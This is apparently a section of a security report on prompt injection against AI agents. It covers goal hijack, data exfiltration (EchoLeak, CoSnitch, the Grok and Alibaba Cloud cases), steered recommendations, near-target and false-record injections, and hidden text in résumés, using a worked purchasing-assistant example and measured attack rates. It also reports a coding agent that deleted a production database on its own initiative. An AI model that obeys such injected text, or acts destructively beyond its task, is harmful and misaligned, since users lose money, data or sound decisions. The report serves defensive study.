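As success rates fall, attacks take more time and effort. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, though they used $500 worth of tokens and led Google to suspend the assistant's account for receiving too much mail. Willison, who named the problem and has followed it since, takes this as a sign that the labs' training is working. An attacker who once needed an afternoon may now need weeks or specialised software, and many will give up or choose another target.

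However, the assistant in the challenge had an easier job than most. Its prompt told it never to reveal credentials, run commands or change its own files because of anything in an email. A purchasing assistant can't ignore its email to that extent because it has to act on what suppliers write. The same model, Opus 4.6, did much worse in Anthropic's computer-use test, where VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

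When attackers fail in a public challenge, that is also weaker evidence of resistance to automated attacks than to human ones. OpenAI ran GPT-Red, an automated attacker, against GPT-5.1 on its own copy of the competition scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. GPT-5.1 is an old model by now, but software like GPT-Red reduces the effort needed for an attack even as training increases it.

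Attackers may not care which company they compromise, so they can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, this would produce one success on average, even if the attempts aren't independent.

A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't prove that prompt injection is solved. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved it in browsers, because no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, but that result included Anthropic's added safeguards. In the September browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without the safeguards and in none with them. If the safeguards failed in 2% of such scenarios, a test of 110 would still have about an 11% chance of showing no failures. New attacks may also differ from the ones tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*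 (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

None of the main developers claims to have a complete fix for prompt injection. OpenAI and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both wrote in December 2025 that one may never come. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Attack success rates have dropped sharply since December 2025, but OpenAI and David C were writing about whether anyone could guarantee resistance, and no success rate measured on known attacks can guarantee that, however low it is.

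A company choosing a model for its purchasing assistant should still prefer one with a lower attack success rate, particularly for summaries and recommendations, which outside checks protect poorly. The rate helps much less in deciding whether the assistant may schedule a payment without approval, because that depends on how much the company would lose if one document in a thousand got through.

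## Wrong objectives: when the agent stops doing the user's task

If that one document in a thousand gets through, the agent may start working towards a goal its user never set. It can drop the assigned task, or finish it and do something extra along the way. Either way, its control flow changes, because it takes actions the task didn't call for or skips actions the task needed.

Two other failures can look similar. An agent can misread its user without any outsider's influence, for example if the purchasing assistant is asked only to compare quotes but also places the order. An outsider can also steer the agent's answer while the agent keeps to its task, as when the assistant compares the quotes but leaves out the cheapest. The agent may then take the same actions it would have taken anyway, and only its reply changes.

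It can be hard to tell from a log whether the agent misread the user or followed an injection, since an unwanted order looks the same in both cases. One way to check is to repeat the task without the outside text, several times because models vary from run to run. If the agent still tries to place the order, the supplier's document probably wasn't the cause. The remedy depends on the cause, because a more carefully worded request can prevent a misreading but does little about an instruction in a supplier's document.

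### One extra step in the purchasing plan

Suppose the supplier quoting 9,800 sends a document that presents a deposit of 200 as a routine part of getting a valid quote. The employee has asked only for a comparison.

| Step | Planned actions | Actions after the assistant accepts the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the three suppliers' emails | Find the three suppliers' emails |
| 2 | Open the 9,200 quote | Open the 9,200 quote |
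| 3 | Open the 9,800 quote | Open the 9,800 quote, which contains the instruction |
| 4 | Open the 10,400 quote | Schedule a payment of 200 to the supplier |
| 5 | Write the comparison | Open the 10,400 quote |
| 6 | | Write the comparison |

The instruction enters the context at step 3, but the payment becomes possible only when the program then asks the model to choose the next action, with the supplier's text in front of it and the payment tool available. The comparison never needs that tool, so the company could remove it for this task. The program could also have fixed its list of actions before opening any email, and that list wouldn't have included a payment.

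An injected goal that is added to the user's task does less damage to the user's work than one that replaces the task, but it is easier to miss. Here, the employee still receives an accurate comparison that recommends the 9,200 quote, and nothing in it gives them a reason to check the payments. If the instruction had replaced the task, they would have received no comparison and would probably have asked why.

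### Why agents are more exposed than chatbots

A person usually reads a chatbot's bad reply before anything else happens, but an agent keeps acting, and each result shapes its next choice. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes how a failure can become "an automated sequence of access, execution, and downstream impact".

In the purchasing example, the company's own payment software returns a genuine confirmation after step 4. The model could reasonably infer from it that the company has chosen this supplier. It might then ask the second agent to tell the supplier to expect an order, or write in its notes that the company has an agreement with the supplier, even if the supplier's document mentioned neither action. If the program deleted the injected sentence at this point, the confirmation would remain in the context and could still mislead the model.

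More steps also give the model more chances to notice a mistake. It might see that the other suppliers don't require a deposit, and then cancel the payment if it hasn't gone out yet. But it can't take back a message that the supplier has already read.

### OWASP's definition of agent goal hijack

In December 2025, OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released a list of ten major risks for agents. The first is agent goal hijack, in which an agent "gets steered toward someone else's objectives", according to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), OWASP's slides on the list by one of the project's co-leads. The longer published definition, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describes attackers "manipulating an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways" through means that include prompts, deceptive tool outputs, messages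 from other agents and poisoned data.

In the slides' example, a user asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an email thread. One message in the thread contains an injected instruction, and Copilot stops summarising and sends earlier emails and attachments out of the organisation.

OWASP's category covers more than replaced or added objectives. The phrase "decision pathways" can also cover an agent that keeps its task but is steered toward a particular answer. The category overlaps with the next entry on the list, tool misuse, in which an agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool harmfully. The purchasing assistant's deposit would fit both entries, so two people sorting the same incidents by OWASP category could get different counts.

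The definition requires an attacker, which separates goal hijack from an agent's own mistakes. Sotiropoulos describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database, although nobody had planted an instruction. OWASP lists that case under "rogue agents", but that entry also includes agents that attackers have compromised.

### What injections on the public web ask for

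*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) reports on a search for injections in ordinary web pages. The search used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which came to 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one site's address).

Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Many came from harmless pages, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. These counts are a lower bound because the method misses unfamiliar wording, most text in other languages, instructions inside images, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents.

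The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, which brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They sorted the injections by purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the injected text is for | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
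| Stopping reuse of personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Exposing the reader as an AI system | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Extracting system prompts or secrets | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

These shares describe the collection, not the web as a whole, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages with injection phrases. A few hosts also account for many of the injections. For example, instructions to write a story appeared on 1,463 pages on only two hosts.

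Most of these injections seem to come from site owners trying to keep AI systems away. In the Common Crawl data, 80.6% came from the site's own operator. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the host counts imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the collection have injections of both kinds. A site owner who wants to protect content from a scraper may well try to disrupt it, for example by making it output random numbers.

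An injection can derail a user's task even if whoever planted it has no interest in harming the user. Some injections replace the task with a request for nonsense or a story. Others add an action to it, including 598 honeypots that try to make an agent reveal itself, for example by contacting an outside address. A further 157 injections try to trigger destructive commands, such as deleting a database, which can do damage only if the model's output can reach a database or a command line.

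AgentDojo's attack success rate doesn't count attacks that only disrupt the user's task, which is the most common aim of injections on the web. A low rate therefore gives little indication of how often a hostile page would leave a user with gibberish.

According to Khodayari and colleagues, 99% of the injections they found are direct attempts to override the model's task. The figure is high partly because the search started from phrases typical of such attempts. The search would tend to miss a document like the supplier's, which only adds a plausible step, with no instruction to abandon anything.

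### How often models obeyed

To test these injections, the researchers picked 100 distinct ones at random, each on a real page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising.

Models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The format made a large difference:

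| Format of the page | Runs in which the model followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small open models did worst, following 8.0% of injections in plain text. Closed models such as GPT followed 0.6% across all formats.

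Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to clues in the markup. About 87% of the injections in the collection were invisible to human visitors, and HTML can show the model that a passage was hidden. Once a program strips the markup, the passage looks like ordinary text. Errors don't explain most of the gap between formats. Some models failed to answer because the pages were too long for them, and counting those runs lowers the measured success rate of injections, but excluding them would raise the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. Developers who convert pages to plain text to save tokens may be removing evidence that helps the model recognize hidden text.

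Recognising an injected instruction didn't always stop the model from following it. In six runs it did both, for instance by warning about the page and then returning the output the instruction specified.

This test did not measure whether injections compromise complete agents. The models had a single task and no tools, and the researchers didn't examine whether the injected text would have influenced later actions. They expect that agents doing other work could be more or less susceptible. Most of the injections were generic text that site owners had left for any AI system that might read it, so the low rates are little evidence of how well an attack prepared for a particular agent would work.

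### Pages that ask agents for money

At a rate of one page in 124,000, an agent that opened 100 random pages would have less than a 0.1% chance of encountering one of these injections. But agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can try to put a page where an agent will look.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler that made the news in July 2026, describes a site of this kind. It poses as documentation for a Python package and uses keywords to rank higher in search results. Text hidden from human visitors tells an AI agent that it can fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The page takes payment by card or in cryptocurrency (about 0.0012 ether), then displays a fake access key. Zscaler linked the same attacker to ten code repositories, which led to similar sites.

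A developer who asks an agent to get some software working might really need to buy a licence, so the payment looks like a means to the developer's own goal. It is still a foreign action if the developer never agreed to spend money. The agent can't settle that by judging whether the purchase seems relevant, because the attacker designed the page to make it seem so. (Zscaler also found a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site with hidden text telling models to treat it as the official one. That attack steers the agent's answer and leaves its task in place.)

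Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these is among the strongest models now. Zscaler reports only one result per model, so some of the other 22 might also pay if they visited such pages often enough.

The test agent had no spending limit, but an ordinary limit might not have helped. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept their prices between $1 and $5 to stay within the limits people typically set for agents.

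Zscaler's evidence shows that someone is trying to make agents pay and that some models will do so in a sandbox, but not that any real agent has lost money this way. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, mentions financial losses, but in an AI-generated summary of news coverage. Even a payment of exactly 0.0012 ether wouldn't prove that an agent sent it, because the site shows the same payment options to human developers.

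## Leaked data: what must be connected for private context to get out

An injection can make an agent send private data to someone who isn't entitled to it, which security specialists call exfiltration. The owner still has the original and may never learn that someone else has a copy, whereas a payment to a fraudulent site at least shows up on a statement.

Exfiltration is a failure of information flow in which data reaches the wrong recipient, often through steps that the system permits. The purchasing assistant is allowed to read the 9,200 quote because it needs the quote to compare prices. It is also allowed to write to the supplier who quoted 9,800, for example to ask about delivery times. A permission system that checks one action at a time will approve both, even if the message reveals the 9,200 price to a competing supplier, which the company never intended.

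### The three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together expose an agent to data theft:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The attacker influences the model through the untrusted content. Without it, an agent can still leak data by mistake, for example by writing to the wrong address, but nobody is directing it. If the agent can't communicate externally, the model may still gather the data as instructed, but the attacker never receives it.

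Suppose the document from the 9,800 supplier contains an instruction to send back the rival quotes. The company could break the path in any of these ways:

| Condition removed | What the company changes | Why the leak fails | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | A separate session reads each supplier's document, with no access to the mailbox or the other quotes, and ordinary software compares the prices | The session that reads the instruction has no rival prices to send | The model can't weigh the offers against each other |
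| Untrusted content | Suppliers enter their prices in a form that accepts only numbers | No supplier's text reaches the model | An employee has to read the delivery terms and conditions |
| External communication | The assistant loses every route to the outside, including messages sent through the second agent | The model may collect the prices, but nothing carries them to the supplier | An employee has to send every enquiry |

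Separate sessions help only if they share no memory. Otherwise the supplier's instruction could get into the assistant's notes, and a later session could read it alongside the rival prices.

The injection still has to work on the model, which is harder now than when Willison described the three conditions in June 2025.

Users can create this combination without noticing. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that encourages people to mix tools from different makers. One tool might read private files while another fetches web pages, and neither maker knows about the other. A single email tool can meet all three conditions, since a mailbox contains private messages, anyone can send text to it, and the agent may be able to reply.

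### Ways out that don't look like sending

An agent that can only read the web can still send information out, because any request for a web page or image sends an address to a server, and the address can contain data. Data can also leave when a chat window automatically loads the images in a model's reply, or when the user clicks a link.

Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* describes a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's mail and documents. Data from a user's mailbox, calendar and files could leave through an image request. The security company Varonis disclosed the flaw in June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it.

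The request can also come later, from a different program. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses an agent that could email its own user without approval. Microsoft presumably considered this harmless because the messages went only to that user. But a message could contain images hosted elsewhere, and opening it triggered requests to outside websites. Even a short request could expose a whole file, because OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create links that let anyone who has them download the file without further sign-in.

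Data can leak without being sent to an outside website. In a 2025 case that Willison describes, an agent that communicated only with GitHub, a code-hosting service, could read public issues, which anyone can file, and its user's private repositories. It could also create pull requests, which are proposals to change code. An attacker could file an issue with an injected instruction that made the agent copy private data into a pull request, where the attacker could read it.

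The conversation may also contain private data that didn't come from a connected account. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes an early leak in Grok, xAI's assistant. The system prompt included the user's name, handle and region, so an attacker could obtain at least those details even if the user had told Grok nothing. xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact. In the purchasing example, the rival quotes enter the context when the assistant opens them, and cutting off its access to the mailbox afterwards wouldn't remove them.

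A list of approved recipients doesn't fully solve the problem. The company would probably put the supplier that quoted 9,800 on the list, because the assistant has to correspond with it. But that supplier is the competitor who most wants to see the 9,200 quote, and the list would only stop the assistant from sending the quote to strangers.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing an injected instruction. If Copilot retrieved that email while working for the employee, it could then collect other data and put it in a request the attacker could observe. The employee didn't have to click anything. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the exposed data could include chat histories, documents and content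 from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service.

All three conditions were present, and the outbound request let the misled assistant leak data. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about the case, reports that the data left through a Microsoft domain that Copilot's security policy allowed. Approving a domain is therefore safe only if no service on it will forward data to outsiders.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the disclosure, and customers didn't have to do anything. It reported no known exploitation against customers, and GCVE's (2025) vulnerability record lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, based on what an attacker could have done.

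The lack of known victims is less reassuring when few parties could have seen the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. An email could make Deep Research search the user's Gmail and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of its own computers. In such cases, the provider may be the only party with records of the theft.

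### Copilot and Grok in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 Microsoft fixed CoSnitch, a flaw that Varonis had found and named in the free consumer version of Copilot. The attacker's instruction arrived in a link (Kantra, 2026, *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*). When the user clicked the link, Copilot opened in the browser where they were already signed in and immediately ran the instruction with their access.

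The data the attacker could reach depended on which services the user had connected, such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or OneDrive, and the attacker needed no additional permissions. Varonis showed that an attacker could steal complete emails, including passwords typed into them, along with calendar details, file names and saved chats. Hexnode attributes the leak to a combination of automatic prompt execution, access to connected services and the ability to fetch web addresses.

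A user who lets Copilot read their email hasn't agreed to let it send that email to someone else. Microsoft's support documentation states that connecting a service doesn't let Copilot reach anything the user's account couldn't already reach. That may be true, but it doesn't address the risk that Copilot will send out data it is allowed to read.

Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and recorded no exploitation, and Varonis found no evidence of any. The final fix came about eight months after Varonis reported the flaw. Users didn't have to do anything, but Kantra recommends disconnecting services that Copilot doesn't need, which would limit what a future flaw could expose.

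The same week, the security company Adversa AI described a leak in Grok. If a user asked Grok to summarise a hostile web page, an attacker could obtain the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and everything they had typed in that conversation. The data could get out because Grok could contact outside web addresses while working on the summary. The user didn't need to have connected an email account or given Grok any files.

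The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that the theft doesn't work against Google's Gemini, because Gemini's code-running tool can't reach outside websites. Adversa's technique still got Gemini to produce material it would normally refuse to provide. Grok and Gemini differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but without a connection to outside websites, the data couldn't have left by this route however Gemini's model responded.

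Adversa's attack was a demonstration with no known victims. It reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix, and the attack still worked on 19 August. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026), published six days later, also reported that xAI had taken no action.

### Alibaba Cloud's request for local data

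In December 2026 the injected text came from a company whose service the user was deliberately using. Alibaba Cloud has an official command-line tool, which lets developers and their agents manage servers and databases. A developer had been using it through an AI agent for about an hour when some of the replies turned into error messages addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists what the messages asked for:

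- the computer's login name and the email address used for code changes
- its public internet address and, where relevant, details of the cloud server it ran on
- the name of the agent and its model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools

The developer's requests needed none of this. An agent that could read local files and configuration settings could have found much of it on the computer, and its own instructions were already in its context. The agent also had a way to send the data. According to *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026), the message told the agent to send its answer to the Alibaba domain it was already using. A rule that allowed connections only to Alibaba would have permitted the leak.

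The developer trusted Alibaba Cloud to answer queries about his servers, but that didn't entitle the company to his agent's instructions. Whether content is untrusted therefore depends partly on the requests it contains. A paid service's reply can be reliable information about that service without giving the service authority to request anything else.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the messages. It said frequent requests from the agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, which was meant to distinguish suspicious traffic from ordinary use. This doesn't fully match what the developer saw, since the service also returned the message after a single request labelled as coming from the official tool. The earlier hour of heavy use may have affected how the service treated him afterwards, but nobody has established that. One other user tried to reproduce the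 behaviour and couldn't.

The developer sent none of the data, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't disclosed whether it received any. It promised to stop returning such measures in the form of prompts and to use countermeasures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use. As of 4 December, it was unclear whether the company had finished the change.

### Limiting where data can go

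The most direct way to prevent these leaks is to restrict the agent's outward connections. Willison lists seventeen reports of such leaks in commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel that would have carried the data.

Closing channels one at a time leaves the undiscovered ones open. CoSnitch was the third Copilot flaw of this kind that Varonis disclosed in 2026. A stricter approach is to block every outbound connection except those on an approved list. OpenAI offers this in Codex, where developers who turn on internet access can limit the domains the agent contacts and the types of web request it makes. Limiting the types of request gives only partial protection, since even a request to read a page can carry data in its address.

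OpenAI goes further with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Ordinary software enforces the restriction, so an injection can't remove it by manipulating the model.

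OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what users lose with the setting on. Search results may be out of date or missing. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies, and it can't download files for analysis. Deep Research, agent mode and features that shop for the user don't work. OpenAI recommends the setting for people who handle sensitive data and considers it unnecessary for most users.

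Lockdown Mode also has gaps. It doesn't affect Codex's network access, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. Injected text can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a cached page and make its answer wrong. OpenAI doesn't promise to prevent every leak, since data might still escape through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

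In organisations, administrators decide which connected apps still work in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them to treat an app as both a possible source of private data and a possible route for leaking it. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data out, but it may bring sensitive information into the conversation. Writing to one is riskier, and OpenAI advises against allowing it unless administrators know that only trusted people can see the result. That advice would cover the GitHub case, in which the agent wrote private data to a page the attacker could read.

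These restrictions suit someone who wants to discuss confidential documents with ChatGPT, but they would stop the purchasing assistant from doing much of its job. To find new suppliers, the assistant has to open websites that nobody has listed in advance and write to people the company has never dealt with.

The company could divide the work instead. One session would search the web for suppliers, given only the goods and quantities needed. Another would hold the quotes and have no outward connection. A hostile page could still mislead the first session, but it would have no quotes to leak. To contact a new supplier, ordinary software could send a standard enquiry written by an employee, so the model would choose the recipient but none of the text.

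The assistant would also be less useful. The session that searches the web couldn't look for offers below 9,200, because it wouldn't have that price. The standard enquiry couldn't answer a supplier's questions.

Negotiation is harder to handle, because the company might sometimes want the assistant to tell one supplier what another has offered. A list of approved destinations can't distinguish that from a leak, since the message goes to the same supplier in both cases. The software would need labels that record where each price came from and who may see it, or an employee would have to read the message before it went out.

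## Altered decisions inside an unchanged task

In decision manipulation, the agent performs the task its user set, with the actions the user would expect, but outside text has influenced a ranking, a judgement or a value in the result. An employee who reads every outgoing message can stop the assistant from revealing the 9,200 quote to a rival. The employee would have more trouble noticing that a supplier's document has biased the assistant's recommendation, because nothing leaves the company and the assistant acts as expected.

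### The wrong supplier, properly approved

Suppose the steering text comes from the supplier that quoted 10,400. The assistant finds the three emails, opens each quote, writes a comparison and sends it to the purchasing manager. It reports all three prices correctly but recommends the 10,400 offer, saying the cheaper suppliers will probably deliver late.

The session log contains the same tool calls, in the same order, as it would if the comparison had not been manipulated, so a monitor that checks the log against the task does not detect the attack. Checking where data went does not reveal it either, because the manager is entitled to see the comparison.

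The later controls then make the error look legitimate. Suppose the company requires a person's approval for any payment above 10,000. The manager reads the assistant's reasons, finds them sensible and approves the purchase. The payment software confirms that the supplier is a registered vendor and that the amount matches the quote. Rules on payees and amounts don't help, because the manager approved paying 10,400 to that supplier. The company has paid 1,200 more than it needed to, and its records show a purchase that passed every check.

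The supplier's document could produce this result in three ways. (A false preference planted in the agent's memory during an earlier session could do it too.)

| | What the document contains | The model's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Text telling AI readers to favour this supplier | It treats the supplier's wishes as part of its job |
| False record | Text laid out like a separate email in which the cheapest supplier raises its price | It attributes the supplier's words to someone else |
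| Persuasion or false advertising | An open claim to the buyer that cheaper parts fail early | It gives an interested party's claim too much weight |

Researchers use the term "data injection" inconsistently. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) applies it to any data from an attacker that influences the agent without an explicit instruction, which would include a false news story that the agent forwards by email. Other researchers reserve it for false records or for hidden text.

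### A seller who steers the buyer's assistant

In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a seller who doesn't know the user can steer an assistant that does. The assistant ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and could make suggestions without being asked. In each trial, it had access to a simulated user's requirements and history and helped the user decide among three options. The seller could write only in the content attached to its own option. It couldn't see the user's information or change the public facts about any option.

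The injected text gave the assistant general directions to focus on the seller's option, relate it to the user's circumstances and offer help with the next steps. The researchers ran 144 trials per condition in each of three simulated environments, with six different models playing the user. They counted how often the user explicitly chose the seller's option:

| Environment | With neutral content | With the injected directions |
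|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Much of the effect came from tailoring the recommendation to the user. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, telling the assistant to focus on the option raised its share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Also telling it to relate the option to the user raised the share to 79.9%. Adding offers of help instead produced a share of only 34.0%, even though the assistant recommended the option in 97.9% of trials. The seller supplied no personal details about the user. The assistant looked them up, as it was allowed to, and used them accurately to argue the seller's case.

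The injected directions also affected whether users chose anything at all. In the same trials, users picked one of the three options 36.1% of the time with neutral content and 89.6% of the time with all the directions in place. A seller can evidently gain sales that would not otherwise have happened, as well as sales that would have gone to a competitor.

In a separate test of longer conversations, the assistant was easier to steer than the user. It supported the outsider's goal at some point in 92% of conversations, up from 32%, but the user gave full approval in only 6 of 25, up from 2.

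All the users were models, so these rates don't predict how people would respond. Every option met the user's basic requirements, so the experiment didn't test whether steering could sell something plainly unsuitable. Because Wang and colleagues compared the injected directions with neutral text, the results don't show how much a good advertisement would have achieved on its own.

### Instructions that ask for almost the right answer

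An instruction to favour one supplier resembles the task more closely than an instruction to upload a password file, and models seem to reject it less reliably. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, call such attacks near-target injections and built a benchmark, NTBench, to measure them. They had a model propose incorrect or harmful variants of each task's correct answer, along with an instruction to produce each variant. In one banking task from AgentDojo, the user wants a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50. The near-target injection is an instruction to pay 51, whereas a conventional injection in the same place is an instruction to set a new account password.

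Each model faced three attempts per test case, with the same instructions for every model. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded on tasks such as answering questions about a document or summarising it:

| Model | Conventional aim | Incorrect variant | Harmful variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
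| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Meta-SecAlign's developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection, but only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse on incorrect variants. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol only against injections with conventional aims would have made it look nearly immune.

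On AgentDojo, incorrect variants succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4% of cases, depending on the model, and conventional attacks in 1.5% to 5.9%. This comparison is less reliable than the one on document tasks because a near-target attack counted as successful once the agent made the specified tool call, whereas a conventional attack had to produce the intended change in the simulated environment. Gong and colleagues also ran the commercial models with reasoning off or set low where they could, so the models might resist attacks better at higher settings. Neither point accounts for the large gap on document tasks, where a model judged both kinds of attack and agreed with human annotators in 91% to 93% of audited cases.

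Developers report low attack success rates for their newest models, but their tests mostly involve conspicuous aims such as stealing or destroying data. The rates are therefore little evidence of how often an injection could change a purchasing recommendation.

### False data that passes for a record

An attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction if the model mistakes the attacker's text for a record from a trusted source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a single tool result can mix trusted and untrusted data. In an email, the mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender can write anything in the body. Ordinary software can locate exactly where the body ends, but a language model infers it from how the text looks, so a passage laid out like a second email, with a false sender,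 can pass for a real one. The agent then continues with the user's task, using the false data.

The researchers added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and compared them with 935 of its conventional instruction injections, using an agent built on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Without any added defence, the conventional injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the false data succeeded 49.1% of the time. Most defences helped only partly:

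| Added defence | Success rate of false data |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan made before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| Rules on tool calls and their values | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

The filter detected none of the 108 attacks. The model that checked actions allowed 94 and flagged 14, but it identified the false data as the reason in only one case. Both checked for departures from the user's task, which these attacks did not cause. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it.

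Random codes make it hard for an attacker to imitate a particular field. They failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list, for example by adding up transactions, because the agent included the fake entry. A purchasing assistant that averages the quotes in its inbox could include a fake quote in the same way.

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it was safe. Text in the proposal's description resembled the record of a completed inspection, so the agents merged code they had never opened. A check on tool calls would have helped here, because the software's own log contained no call to fetch the code. Such a check would not detect a biased judgement, because no call would be missing from the log.

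### Hidden text in job applications and research papers

Job applicants were hiding text from human readers before language models screened résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ, some dating back to 2019. Its detector looked for text too small or too close to the background colour to see, then used a language model to judge whether someone had hidden it deliberately.

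The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Manual checks suggested that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, which would leave roughly 1,750 real cases plus any it missed. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Applicants had hidden lists of skills, job requirements or invented experience, and the earliest cases were probably meant for keyword searches. These figures count attempts, which may not have helped the applicants.

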